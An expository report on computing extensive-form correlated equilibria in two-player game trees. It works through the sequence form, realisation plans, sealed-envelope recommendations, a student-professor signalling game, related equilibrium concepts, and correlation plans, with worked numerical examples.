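# Computing extensive-form correlated equilibria in two-player games with the sequence form and correlation plans

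## What are the strategies in a game tree, and how does the sequence form describe them?

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model of a situation where several parties make decisions one after another, often with only partial knowledge of what the others have done. Game theorists draw it as a tree whose branches are the possible moves. Examples include poker, negotiations and auctions (Farina, 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*).

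Players in a game tree usually act independently. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), a mediator coordinates them by recommending one move at a time, so that nobody gains by disobeying. *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) introduced the concept and showed that a manageable number of linear constraints describes every EFCE in two-player games without chance moves, provided the players forget nothing. A computer can therefore find the best EFCE, such as the one with the highest total payoff, even when the players have far too many strategies to list. The method builds on the sequence form, an older and very compact way to describe what a single player does in a tree.

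### Game trees, information sets and perfect recall

Play begins at the root of the tree and follows the branches to a leaf, where each player receives a payoff. At every node before the leaf, either a player or chance picks the next branch. Chance moves, such as dealing a hand of cards, follow probabilities that everyone knows.

Players often cannot see everything that has happened in a game. Kuhn modeled this in 1953 with information sets. An information set is a set of decision nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart when choosing a move. The player has the same moves available at every node in the set.

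*Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) uses a small tree with three information sets and no chance moves. Player 1 first chooses L or R, and R ends the game. After L, player 2 chooses l or r, and then player 1 chooses S or T without having seen player 2's choice.

| Moves on the path | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 4 |
| L, l, S | 0 | 1 |
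| L, l, T | 2 | 0 |
| L, r, S | 6 | 0 |
| L, r, T | 5 | 2 |

Player 1's second information set contains two nodes, one after l and one after r.

The players in this tree have perfect recall, meaning they remember all their own earlier moves and observations. One can check this on the tree by confirming that, for each information set, the player who moves there has made the same earlier moves on the way to every node in the set. For example, Player 1 has played L on the way to both nodes where S and T are available. Bridge is a standard example of a game without perfect recall, if one treats the two partners as a single player. That player sees one hand and bids, then has to bid from the other hand without being able to see the first.

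### Strategies, and how many of them there are

A pure strategy specifies a move at every information set of the player. Player 1 has two information sets with two moves each, and so has four pure strategies: LS, LT, RS and RT. The last two differ only in the move at an information set that player 1 cannot reach after playing R. A reduced strategy specifies a move at every information set that the player's own earlier moves leave reachable and omits the rest, so player 1 has three reduced strategies: LS, LT and R.

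Players can also randomise in two ways. A player using a mixed strategy draws one complete plan at random before the game and then follows it. A player using a behaviour strategy draws a move at random when reaching each information set.

The traditional way to analyse a game tree is to convert it to its normal form, a table with one row for each strategy of player 1, one column for each strategy of player 2, and the resulting payoffs in the cells, and then look for a Nash equilibrium. This is a pair of mixed strategies, each of which is a best response to the other. The example gives a table of three rows and two columns, and it has more than one equilibrium. In one, player 1 plays L and then S with probability 2/3, while player 2 plays r with probability 2/3. The expected payoffs are 4 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. In others, player 1 plays R, deterred from L because player 2 would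 answer it with l with probability at least 2/3. The payoffs are then 3 and 4. Which equilibrium is best depends on the objective, but the second kind has the larger sum of payoffs.

For larger trees the table becomes unmanageable because of parallel information sets, which a player tells apart by what they have observed rather than by their own earlier moves. Suppose player 2 opens the game with one of 20 moves, and player 1 sees the move and replies with one of two moves. The tree has only 61 nodes: the root, 20 nodes for player 1 and 40 leaves. But player 1 has 20 information sets, and a strategy specifies a reply at each of them, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strategies. Using reduced strategies does not lower this number, because no move of player 1 makes any of the 20 sets unreachable.

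Von Stengel's lecture slides, *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, give the same construction for any number of information sets. They add a harder case, a family of trees with few moves per node and no subgames that one could solve separately first. A tree of n nodes in this family still leaves each player with about 2^√(n/2) reduced strategies, or roughly a million at 800 nodes. If both players have a million strategies, the table has about a trillion cells, and a mediator who wanted to draw a pair of strategies at random would need a probability for each one.

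Behaviour strategies are much smaller, since they need only one number per move. In the example, play reaches the leaf after L, r and S with probability β(L)·β(r)·β(S), where β(c) is the probability of move c. Player 1 controls two of these three factors, and because they are multiplied together, the expected payoff is not linear in that player's strategy even when the opponent's play is fixed. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, lists this as the main drawback of behaviour strategies, because the payoff is not even convex in them and the standard tools of optimisation therefore lose their guarantees.

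### Sequences and realisation plans

The sequence form removes the products by replacing each with a single variable. A sequence is the list of one player's moves on a path from the root, and it may be empty (∅). Player 1's sequences in the example are ∅, L, R, LS and LT; player 2's are ∅, l and r. Under perfect recall, the last move of a sequence determines all the earlier ones, because only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to the information set where that last move is made. A player thus has exactly one sequence per move, plus the empty one. In the game with 20 parallel information sets, player 1 has 41 sequences but more than a million strategies.

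A realisation plan x assigns to each sequence σ the probability x(σ) that the player makes all the moves in σ, provided the opponent and chance make the moves that allow it. For a behaviour strategy β, x(σ) is the product of the probabilities of the moves in σ, so x(LS) = β(L)·β(S). For a mixed strategy, x(σ) is the total probability of the pure strategies that prescribe all those moves.

Let σ_h be the sequence of own moves that leads the player to information set h, and σ_h c the same sequence with the move c added. Every realisation plan satisfies

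x(∅) = 1, and Σ_c x(σ_h c) = x(σ_h) for each information set h of the player,

where the sum runs over the moves c at h. For player 1 in the example the equations are x(∅) = 1, x(L) + x(R) = x(∅) and x(LS) + x(LT) = x(L). There is one equation per information set, plus the first. Farina's slides describe the numbers as probability flows. One unit of probability starts at the empty sequence and divides at each information set among the moves there. Parallel information sets do not share the incoming amount between them, however. Each receives the whole of it, since the player needs a complete answer for whatever they may observe.

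These equations, together with x(σ) ≥ 0, are also sufficient: any vector that satisfies them is the realisation plan of some mixed strategy. Von Stengel's 1999 chapter credits the result to Koller and Megiddo and to his own earlier work, and the proof is short. A pure strategy satisfies the equations, because it picks exactly one move at each information set that its own moves lead to. A mixed strategy is a weighted average of pure ones, and averaging preserves linear equations. For the other direction, take any non-negative x that satisfies the equations and let the player choose move c at information set h with probability

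β(c) = x(σ_h c) / x(σ_h).

These probabilities add up to one by the equation for h. If x(σ_h) is zero, the player never reaches h and any probabilities can be chosen there. Multiplying the fractions along a sequence σ cancels everything except x(σ), so the behaviour strategy β has the realisation plan x. A player who draws all the moves of β independently in advance is playing a mixed strategy with the same plan.

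The definition of σ_h relies on perfect recall. If a player could reach h by two different sequences of their own moves, the right-hand side of the equation and the denominator of the fraction would have no single value.

The same argument proves Kuhn's theorem of 1953. For a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, one that reaches each node of the tree with the same probability whatever the opponent does. Suppose player 1 draws LS with probability 1/2, LT with 1/4 and R with 1/4. The realisation plan has x(L) = 3/4, x(R) = 1/4, x(LS) = 1/2 and x(LT) = 1/4. The equivalent behaviour strategy plays L with probability x(L) = 3/4, and then S with probability x(LS)/x(L) = (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

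A realisation plan discards some information about a mixed strategy. Suppose a player observes heads or tails and replies up or down. One mixed strategy is to toss a private fair coin beforehand to choose between the plans "up in both cases" and "down in both cases". A second uses the coin to choose between "up after heads, down after tails" and the reverse. Under both strategies, each reply has probability 1/2 after each observation, so the realisation plans are identical. The strategies differ only in how the actual reply relates to the reply the player would have given after the other observation. No single play of the game contains both replies, so the difference affects nobody's payoff.

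### Polytopes and linear programs

A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, such as a polygon in the plane or a cube in three dimensions. Its corners are called vertices, and every point in it is a weighted average of them. A player's realisation plans form a polytope whose vertices are the reduced strategies. Researchers now often call this polytope a treeplex, a name that *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) traces to Hoda and colleagues in 2010.

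In the small example, player 1's polytope is a triangle with corners LS, LT and R. In the game with 20 parallel information sets, it is a 20-dimensional cube with 2^20 corners but only 40 flat sides. The sequence form is much smaller than the normal form here because it lists the sides instead of the corners. A polytope with many corners does not always have few sides, and this becomes the central difficulty for correlated play.

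A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. If these constraints define a non-empty polytope, at least one of its vertices is optimal, and good algorithms find one without checking every vertex. Each linear program has a dual, a second linear program that has one variable for each constraint of the first and minimises where the first maximises. By the duality theorem, if both programs have feasible solutions, their optimal values are equal.

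Games fit this machinery because expected payoffs are simple in terms of sequences. Each leaf belongs to one sequence σ of player 1 and one sequence τ of player 2. With independent play the probability of reaching it is x(σ)·y(τ), times the probabilities of any chance moves on the way. Let a(σ,τ) be player 1's payoff at the leaf with that pair of sequences, multiplied by its chance probabilities. If several leaves share the pair, add them up; if none has it, set the entry to zero. Player 1's expected payoff is then

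Σ a(σ,τ)·x(σ)·y(τ), summed over all pairs of sequences,

or xᵀAy in matrix notation. The expression is bilinear: linear in x when y is fixed, and linear in y when x is fixed. In the example the matrix A has 15 entries, of which at most five, one per leaf, can differ from zero. For the first equilibrium, where x(LS) = 2/3, x(LT) = 1/3, y(l) = 1/3 and y(r) = 2/3, player 1's payoff is 0·(2/9) + 6·(4/9) + 2·(1/9) + 5·(2/9) = 4, as it should be.

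### The linear program for zero-sum games

A best response to a known y is therefore the solution of a linear program over player 1's realisation plans. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a single linear program solves the whole game. Player 2 wants the plan y that makes player 1's best-response payoff as small as possible. As it stands this is a minimum over a maximum, which is not a linear program. Duality repairs it by replacing player 1's maximisation with a minimisation of equal value, and player 2 can then carry out both minimisations at once. Write player 1's equations as Ex = e and player 2's as Fy = f. The problem becomes

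minimise eᵀu subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay, Fy = f and y ≥ 0,

with one new variable in u for each of player 1's equations.

The small tree shows what these variables mean. Let player 2 simply pay player 1 the amounts in the first payoff column. The program is to minimise u₀ subject to

- u₀ ≥ u₁
- u₁ ≥ 3 and u₁ ≥ u₂
- u₂ ≥ 6y(r) and u₂ ≥ 2y(l) + 5y(r)
- y(l) + y(r) = 1, with neither probability negative.

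At the optimum, u₂ can be read as what player 1 can secure at the second information set by choosing the better of S and T, and u₁ as what player 1 can secure at the first by choosing the better of R and L. The inequalities encode backward induction, except that y is not yet fixed. The value is 3, which player 2 attains with any y(r) up to 1/3, and player 1 plays R.

Romanovsky (1962), in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, first reduced zero-sum games with perfect recall to a problem of this size. The note appeared in a Soviet journal, and researchers writing in English overlooked it for about three decades. Koller and Megiddo (1992), in *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form*, derived the sequence equations independently but used them for only one player. They kept pure strategies for the other, which left a linear program with few variables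 and possibly exponentially many inequalities, which their algorithm generated as needed. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, used the sequence equations for both players and named the sequence form. The resulting linear program is proportional in size to the tree.

### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

An algorithm is polynomial-time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Doubling the input may then multiply the work by four or eight, whereas an exponential algorithm can double its work each time the input grows by a single item. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. A linear program over the normal form therefore takes time polynomial in the size of the table, but the table can be exponentially larger than the tree. That method can thus take time exponential in the size of the tree, whereas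 the sequence-form program for zero-sum games takes polynomial time.

For some problems nobody has found such a method, and the standard evidence that none exists is a proof that the problem is NP-hard. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, but this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is unproved. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, so particular games, or whole families of games, may still be easy to solve.

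Koller and Megiddo gave a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games in which the players have perfect recall. They also proved that deciding whether a player without perfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. Such a player's best behaviour strategy may even require irrational probabilities, whereas a linear program with rational data always has a rational optimal solution if it has an optimal solution at all.

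Later work on the sequence form has mostly studied equilibria that satisfy stricter requirements than Nash's. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a selection method in terms of sequences, so that its system of equations grows far more slowly than the exponential growth in the reduced normal form. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for another refinement, in which players make worse mistakes less often than milder ones. The algorithm builds this restriction into a sequence-form polytope.

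Outside zero-sum games, the sequence form still keeps the problem small, but the problem is no longer a linear program. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed in 1996 how to find one Nash equilibrium of a two-player tree by applying Lemke's pivoting algorithm to a system of the same size as the tree. That system combines linear constraints with the condition that players give positive probability only to best responses. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest sum of payoffs is NP-hard, even for games given as a table. When the players act independently, their expected payoffs depend on the products x(σ)·y(τ). A mediator who draws the moves jointly can replace each product with a single joint probability, which makes the expected payoffs linear in the unknowns. These joint probabilities are entries of what von Stengel and Forges call a correlation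 plan.

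## What is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium?

Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws one strategy for each player from a joint probability distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own strategy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

### Aumann's correlated equilibrium

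The game of Chicken is a standard example. Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each either yields or drives on. The first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff.

| | Driver 2 yields | Driver 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability 1/3. A driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other will yield, so she gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to yield or drive on, so yielding gives 4 on average and driving on gives 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and their expected payoffs add up to 10. The highest total in any Nash equilibrium is 28/3, or about 9.3.

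Let μ(p,q) be the probability that the mediator draws strategy p for player 1 and q for player 2. Player 1's condition is

Σ_q μ(p,q)·[u₁(p,q) − u₁(p′,q)] ≥ 0 for every recommended p and every alternative p′,

and player 2's is analogous. These incentive constraints are linear in μ. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies them, with a μ that draws the two strategies independently.

Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023) explain in *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria* that Aumann's original definition allowed the mediator to send arbitrary signals. Recommendations are enough because of the revelation principle. In any equilibrium with such signals, the mediator can work out how each player would respond and recommend that response directly. The player then knows no more than they would have from the signal, so they have no new way to profit from disobeying.

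Aumann's definition, applied to the normal form of a game tree, gives the normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), which von Stengel and Forges call CE. Each player receives a whole strategy before play begins. In the earlier game with 20 parallel information sets, player 1 would learn all 20 replies in advance but need only one. The other 19 may still reveal something about what player 2 will do, which player 1 can use to deviate.

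### One sealed envelope per information set

*Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* changes only the time at which the players learn their recommendations. The mediator again draws a strategy for each player before the game starts, but now seals each recommended move in its own envelope, marked with the information set where it applies. The player opens an envelope only on reaching that set. The mediator does not react to what happens during play, since the envelopes' contents are already fixed.

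After opening an envelope, a player can make a move other than the recommended one. The player can then play in any way but receives no more recommendations. The opponent learns only what the game itself reveals, and *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving Correlated Equilibria* (2022) states explicitly that the other players continue to receive recommendations. Later papers use the term "trigger" for the recommendation at which a player starts to deviate.

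The distribution μ is an EFCE if no trigger leads to a gain. For player 1 this means that

E[u₁ | h, c] ≥ E[u₁ | h, c, then β]

for every information set h of player 1, every move c that the mediator recommends there with positive probability when play reaches h, and every plan β for h and the player's later information sets. The left side is the expected payoff from obeying to the end, and the right side is the expected payoff from switching to β. Both are averages over everything that player 1 cannot see, given that play has reached h and the envelope contains c. With perfect recall, h and c also determine which recommendations the player has opened and followed so far. They are the moves in the sequence σ_h c.

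The mediator needs to recommend only reduced strategies. A player who obeys never reaches the information sets that a reduced strategy leaves out, and a player who deviates gets no envelope there. If the mediator also filled those envelopes and gave them to deviators, a deviator could ignore them, so withholding them cannot create a new profitable deviation. Any equilibrium with the extra envelopes therefore remains an equilibrium without them, and play reaches each leaf with the same probability.

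If each player has only one information set, each has a single envelope to open, so the EFCE coincides with the NFCE.

### The student and the professor

Von Stengel and Forges use a signalling game to show how much the timing can matter. A student is good or bad with probability 1/2 each, and only the student knows which. The student sends the professor one of two signals, X or Y. Neither signal has a meaning of its own or directly affects the payoffs. The professor sees the signal and then accepts or refuses the student.

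| | Payoff to the student | Payoff to the professor |
|---|---|---|
| Professor accepts a good student | 4 | 10 |
| Professor accepts a bad student | 6 | 0 |
| Professor refuses | 0 | 6 |

The student has two information sets, one for each type, and the professor has one for each signal. In the normal form, let XY be the strategy of sending X if the student is good and Y if the student is bad, and similarly for the others. The expected payoffs are below, with the student's first.

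| | Accept both | Accept only X | Accept only Y | Refuse both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XX | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| XY | 5, 5 | 2, 8 | 3, 3 | 0, 6 |
| YX | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 2, 8 | 0, 6 |
| YY | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |

In every NFCE the professor refuses everyone, so the student gets 0 and the professor gets 6. To prove this, we first rule out the advice to accept both, which the professor would never follow because refusing both gives 6 instead of 5. For each student strategy s, let a(s) be the probability that the mediator draws s together with "accept only X", and b(s) the probability that it draws s together with "accept only Y".

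- A student with the recommendation XY gets 2a(XY) + 3b(XY) by obeying, 5a(XY) by always sending X, and 5b(XY) by always sending Y. (These amounts still need dividing by the probability of the recommendation, which does not affect the comparison.) Neither deviation is profitable only if a(XY) = b(XY). By the same argument, a(YX) = b(YX).
- A professor with the recommendation "accept only X" must not prefer to refuse both, which requires 2a(XY) ≥ a(XX) + 3a(YX). For "accept only Y" the condition is 2b(YX) ≥ b(YY) + 3b(XY).

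Adding the professor's two conditions and using the student's equalities gives

2[a(XY) + a(YX)] ≥ 3[a(XY) + a(YX)] + a(XX) + b(YY).

Since no probability is negative, all four terms must be zero, which leaves only b(XX) and a(YY). A student with the recommendation XX would switch to YY if b(XX) were larger than a(XX), so b(XX) is also zero. By symmetry, a(YY) is zero too, so only "refuse both" remains.

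A bad student who knows the whole strategy also knows which signal a good student would send, and can copy it. Sealed envelopes hide this signal from the bad student. The mediator tosses a fair coin to choose X or Y as a password. The good student's envelope contains the password, and the professor's envelopes recommend accepting the password and refusing the other signal. The bad student's envelope contains X or Y according to a second, independent coin toss.

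Everyone now obeys. A good student gets 4 by sending the password and would get 0 by sending the other signal. A bad student has a 1/2 chance of acceptance with either signal, and so gains nothing by disobeying. When the professor sees the password, the student is good with probability 2/3, so accepting gives the professor 10·(2/3), or about 6.7, which is more than the 6 from refusing. The other signal can only come from a bad student, so the professor does better to refuse.

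Under this arrangement, the professor always accepts a good student and accepts a bad one with probability 1/2. The student's expected payoff is (1/2)·4 + (1/4)·6 = 3.5, and the professor's is (1/2)·10 + (1/4)·6 = 6.5. Both are better off than in any NFCE. Their total of 10 is the most any acceptance rule could give them, because accepting a good student produces a total of 14 and every other outcome produces 6.

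With M signals instead of two, a bad student guesses the password with probability 1/M, so the payoffs become 2 + 3/M for the student and 8 − 3/M for the professor. As M grows, they approach 2 and 8, which is what the players would get if the professor could see the student's type.

A game can have many EFCEs, and the mediator chooses among them according to its objective. With two signals, the mediator could also put the password in the bad student's envelope with probability 2/3. The professor is then indifferent about accepting it, and the payoffs are 4 and 6. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025) retell the same game as a job application in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, with an eager and a generic cover letter as the signals. Because the game has a chance move, it falls outside the class that the linear program of von Stengel and Forges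 solves. This report later uses the game to give a table of joint probabilities that looks consistent but that no mediator could produce.

### Other equilibria with a mediator

Researchers have defined several related concepts by changing what the mediator reveals and when a player may depart.

| Concept | What the mediator reveals | When a player may depart | What a departing player can do |
|---|---|---|---|
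| NFCE | The whole strategy, before play | After seeing it | Play any strategy |
| EFCE | One move at each information set reached | After seeing the move | Play anything from there on, without further recommendations |
| Agent-form (AFCE) | One move at each information set reached | After seeing the move | Change that move only, then obey again |
| Extensive-form coarse (EFCCE) | One move at each information set reached | On reaching the set, before seeing the move | Play anything from there on, without further recommendations |
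| Normal-form coarse (NFCCE) | The whole strategy, to players who have committed to it | Before play, without seeing anything | Play any strategy |
| Communication | A move in reply to the player's report | When reporting and when moving | Lie, disobey and go on reporting |

In the AFCE, which Forges introduced in 1993, a separate agent of the player makes the decision at each information set. One agent's disobedience does not commit the others to disobey, so the mediator keeps giving recommendations after a deviation, as Farina, Ling and colleagues note in *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019). An agent may therefore have to act at an information set that the player's recommended moves rule out, so the mediator must use full strategies.

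In the coarse versions, players decide whether to commit to their recommendations before seeing them. Moulin and Vial proposed this for normal-form games in 1978. *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) extended it to game trees as the normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE). *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, 2019) added the extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE), in which the player makes a separate commitment at each information set.

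Communication equilibria, which Myerson and Forges introduced in 1986, differ more fundamentally. The mediator also receives reports from the players, and its advice to one player may depend on what another has reported, so a distribution over pairs of strategies no longer fully describes play. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) gives an example where this helps both players. In half of the plays, one player has to guess a coin toss, and both gain a point if the guess is right. A mediator who learns the result from a bystander can pass it on, but one who fixes all recommendations before the toss cannot. Over the whole game, each player can get 3/4 with communication, compared with 1/2 in every NFCCE.

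Zhang and colleagues describe most of these concepts by the questions a deviator may ask about the recommended strategy. In an NFCCE the deviator may ask no questions, in an EFCE the deviator learns the recommended move at each information set reached, and in an NFCE the deviator learns the whole strategy. They also study linear correlated equilibria, in which the deviator may ask any number of questions at each decision, including about information sets that play has not reached. Earlier answers still limit which questions the deviator can ask, so this concept lies between the NFCE and the EFCE.

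### Which equilibria contain which

The more a player knows when deciding whether to deviate, the more deviations the mediator has to deter and the fewer distributions qualify. This gives the chain

Nash ⊆ NFCE ⊆ EFCE ⊆ EFCCE ⊆ NFCCE.

A player who knows a whole strategy can imitate any EFCE deviation by obeying up to the trigger and then switching. If obeying is best after every recommendation at an information set, it is also best on average before the player sees the recommendation, so every EFCE is an EFCCE. A player who stops obeying before the game could do just as well by waiting until the first information set and stopping there. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so it has equilibria of all five kinds.

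The best total payoff never falls along the chain. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm measured the differences in a bargaining game between a smuggler and a sheriff. In one small version, the highest total was 9.08 for the EFCE, 9.57 for the EFCCE and 13.64 for the NFCCE. In several larger versions, the EFCE and EFCCE totals were equal and the NFCCE total was higher. The gap between correlated and coarse equilibria can be arbitrarily large. Celli and colleagues constructed a family of games in which the best NFCE has a total payoff of 1, while the best NFCCE total can be made as large as desired. Each player in these games has a single information set, so the same gap separates the EFCE from the NFCCE.

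For every EFCE, there is an AFCE that reaches each leaf with the same probability. The mediator can use fixed moves for the recommendations that a reduced strategy omits, so a deviator learns nothing about the opponent from them. Changing one move and then obeying later recommendations is then one of the deviations that the EFCE already deters.

Neither the set of AFCEs nor the set of NFCCEs contains the other. Celli and colleagues stated that every NFCCE is an AFCE, but Cheval and colleagues gave a small counterexample. In it, two players each choose d, s or ℓ without seeing the other's choice. If either chooses d, both get 2. If both choose s or both choose ℓ, both get 0. If one chooses s and the other ℓ, the player who chose s gets 5 and the other gets 1.

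Suppose the mediator recommends (s, ℓ) or (ℓ, s) with probability 1/2 each, so each player's expected payoff is 3. A player who refuses to commit in advance can get at most 2.5, by choosing s, so this distribution is an NFCCE. It is not an AFCE, because a player who has seen the recommendation ℓ expects 1 from following it and 2 from choosing d.

The converse fails even with one active player. Suppose the player can stay out for a payoff of 0, or enter and then choose a payoff of 1 or −1. The mediator recommends staying out and, after entry, choosing −1. Changing only the first move lowers the payoff to −1, and changing only the second has no effect because play never reaches it, so this is an AFCE. It is not an NFCCE, because the player can plan from the start to enter and take 1.

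### Empty threats and the enforcement of the envelopes

Von Stengel and Forges caution that an EFCE does not require players to act in their own interest at information sets that equilibrium play never reaches, a
condition called sequential rationality. For example, in the small tree with moves L and R from the previous section, the mediator can recommend R to player 1 and put l in player 2's envelope. This deters player 1 from choosing L, as in the Nash equilibria with payoffs 3 and 4. The result is an EFCE with a total payoff of 7, the highest at any leaf.

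Player 2 never opens the envelope, so no incentive constraint applies to l. The game after L has only one correlated equilibrium, which gives player 1 an expected payoff of 4. If play after L also had to be an equilibrium, player 1 would choose L, and the total would fall from 7 to 4⅔. The optimal EFCE may thus depend on a threat that player 2 would have no good reason to carry out. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill et al., 2020) studies a stricter requirement called observable sequential rationality.

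The other caveat is that somebody must make sure players open only the envelopes for information sets they have reached. In the signalling game, a bad student must not be able to open the good student's envelope.

Asking the student to report their type would not work, because a bad student could claim to be good and follow the good student's instructions, and a good student could do the reverse. In any communication equilibrium, both types must therefore have the same chance of acceptance. Half of the accepted students would then be bad, so the professor would get 5 on average from accepting and 6 from refusing, and would refuse everyone, as in the NFCE. The gain from the EFCE requires a mediator who can verify the student's type, or a physical arrangement with the same effect.

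Zhang and Sandholm object that such a mediator is odd. In their framework, the players in an EFCE can withhold information from the mediator but cannot lie, and the mediator remembers only its exchange with the player who is currently moving. A rational mediator would normally remember what one player revealed and use it to advise the other. They argue that many proposed applications of correlated equilibria should therefore use communication equilibria, or certification equilibria, in which players can prove some of what they know. The objection is weaker when the recommendations are actually fixed before play, as with sealed orders.

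Celli and colleagues raise the more practical difficulty that players need a message at every information set they reach. Colluding bidders, for example, may be able to agree on a plan before an auction but cannot legally communicate during it. An NFCE or NFCCE suits that situation better, because the mediator contacts each player only once, before the game.

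## How can correlated play be written as a point in a polytope?

When two players act independently, the probability that player 1's strategy contains the sequence σ and player 2's contains τ is the product x(σ)·y(τ). (A strategy contains a sequence if it prescribes every move in it, so every strategy contains ∅.) A mediator who draws the two strategies jointly can make this probability larger or smaller than the product, so von Stengel and Forges give it a variable of its own:

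z(σ,τ) = Σ μ(p,q), summed over all reduced strategies p that contain σ and q that contain τ.

Here μ(p,q) is the probability that the mediator draws p and q. The vector z is the correlation plan of μ. Cheval and colleagues and *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) instead use "correlation plan" for the distribution μ itself, which can be exponentially longer than z.

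Take the small tree in which player 1 chooses L or R, player 2 answers L with l or r, and player 1 then chooses S or T without seeing the answer. Suppose the mediator draws (LS, r) with probability 1/2, (LT, l) with probability 1/4 and (R, l) with probability 1/4. The correlation plan is

| | ∅ | l | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| R | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| LS | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
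| LT | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The first column is player 1's realisation plan and the first row is player 2's. Each other entry is the probability that the mediator recommends that pair of sequences together. The mediator recommends LS and r together half the time, whereas independent players with the same realisation plans would play both a quarter of the time.

Expected payoffs are now linear in z, and player 1's is Σ a(σ,τ)·z(σ,τ), with the same payoff matrix as before. In the example it is 3·(1/4) + 2·(1/4) + 6·(1/2) = 4.25, compared with 3.125 if the players drew their strategies independently. This distribution is not an equilibrium, because if player 2 has to move and reads the recommendation l, player 2 knows that T will follow and does better by playing r.

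### Why the probabilities of the leaves are not enough

Only five of the 15 entries in the table belong to leaves, and those five determine both players' payoffs from obeying. The other ten are kept because a player who considers disobeying needs to know what the opponent would do in a part of the tree that obedient play never reaches.

Suppose the mediator always recommends R to player 1. The game then ends at once and player 1 gets 3, whatever player 2's envelope contains. If it always contains l, the threat deters player 1 from switching to L, as before. If it always contains r, player 1 disobeys, because playing L and then S yields 6. The leaf probabilities are the same in both cases, but only the first is an EFCE. The correlation plan distinguishes the two cases because z(R,l) is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

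The same entries appear in the incentive constraints when the mediator randomises. A player 1 who reads R and switches to L followed by S gains nothing if

3·z(R,∅) ≥ 0·z(R,l) + 6·z(R,r),

and the constraint for L followed by T is 3·z(R,∅) ≥ 2·z(R,l) + 5·z(R,r). Both are linear in z. *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* gives the general rule. If player 1 departs from the recommendation c at information set h, the payoff depends on the numbers z(σ_h c, τ), where τ runs over player 2's sequences on the way to the leaves that lie beyond h. The recommended sequence σ_h c stays in the formula even though the player does not carry it out, because it is what the player has learned about the mediator's draw.

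The probability of reaching each leaf is enough to describe correlated play when no player wants to disobey. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, study two team-mates who share their winnings and play against a common opponent. Earlier work had described such a team by one number per leaf. Farina, Celli and colleagues instead use correlation plans, which are often longer but let them compute the team's best responses much faster. When players' interests conflict, leaf probabilities are not enough. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, call this difference a critical separation between team games and general correlation, and point out that general correlation also requires each player's marginal strategy.

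### The equations in each row and column

Every correlation plan satisfies z(∅,∅) = 1 and z(σ,τ) ≥ 0, since its entries are probabilities and every strategy contains the empty sequence. It also satisfies the sequence-form equations in every column and every row:

- Σ_c z(σ_h c, τ) = z(σ_h, τ) for each information set h of player 1 and each sequence τ of player 2;
- Σ_d z(σ, τ_k d) = z(σ, τ_k) for each information set k of player 2 and each sequence σ of player 1.

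Here τ_k is the sequence of player 2's own moves that leads to k, and the sums run over the moves at h and at k.

To derive the column equation for a fixed τ, we consider only the pairs (p,q) in which q contains τ. If p contains σ_h, then player 1's own moves leave h reachable, so p prescribes exactly one move there. The strategies that contain σ_h therefore split into disjoint groups, one for each move c, consisting of the strategies that contain σ_h c. Summing μ(p,q) group by group gives the left side of the equation, and summing over all the groups at once gives the right side. The row equation follows in the same way with the players exchanged.

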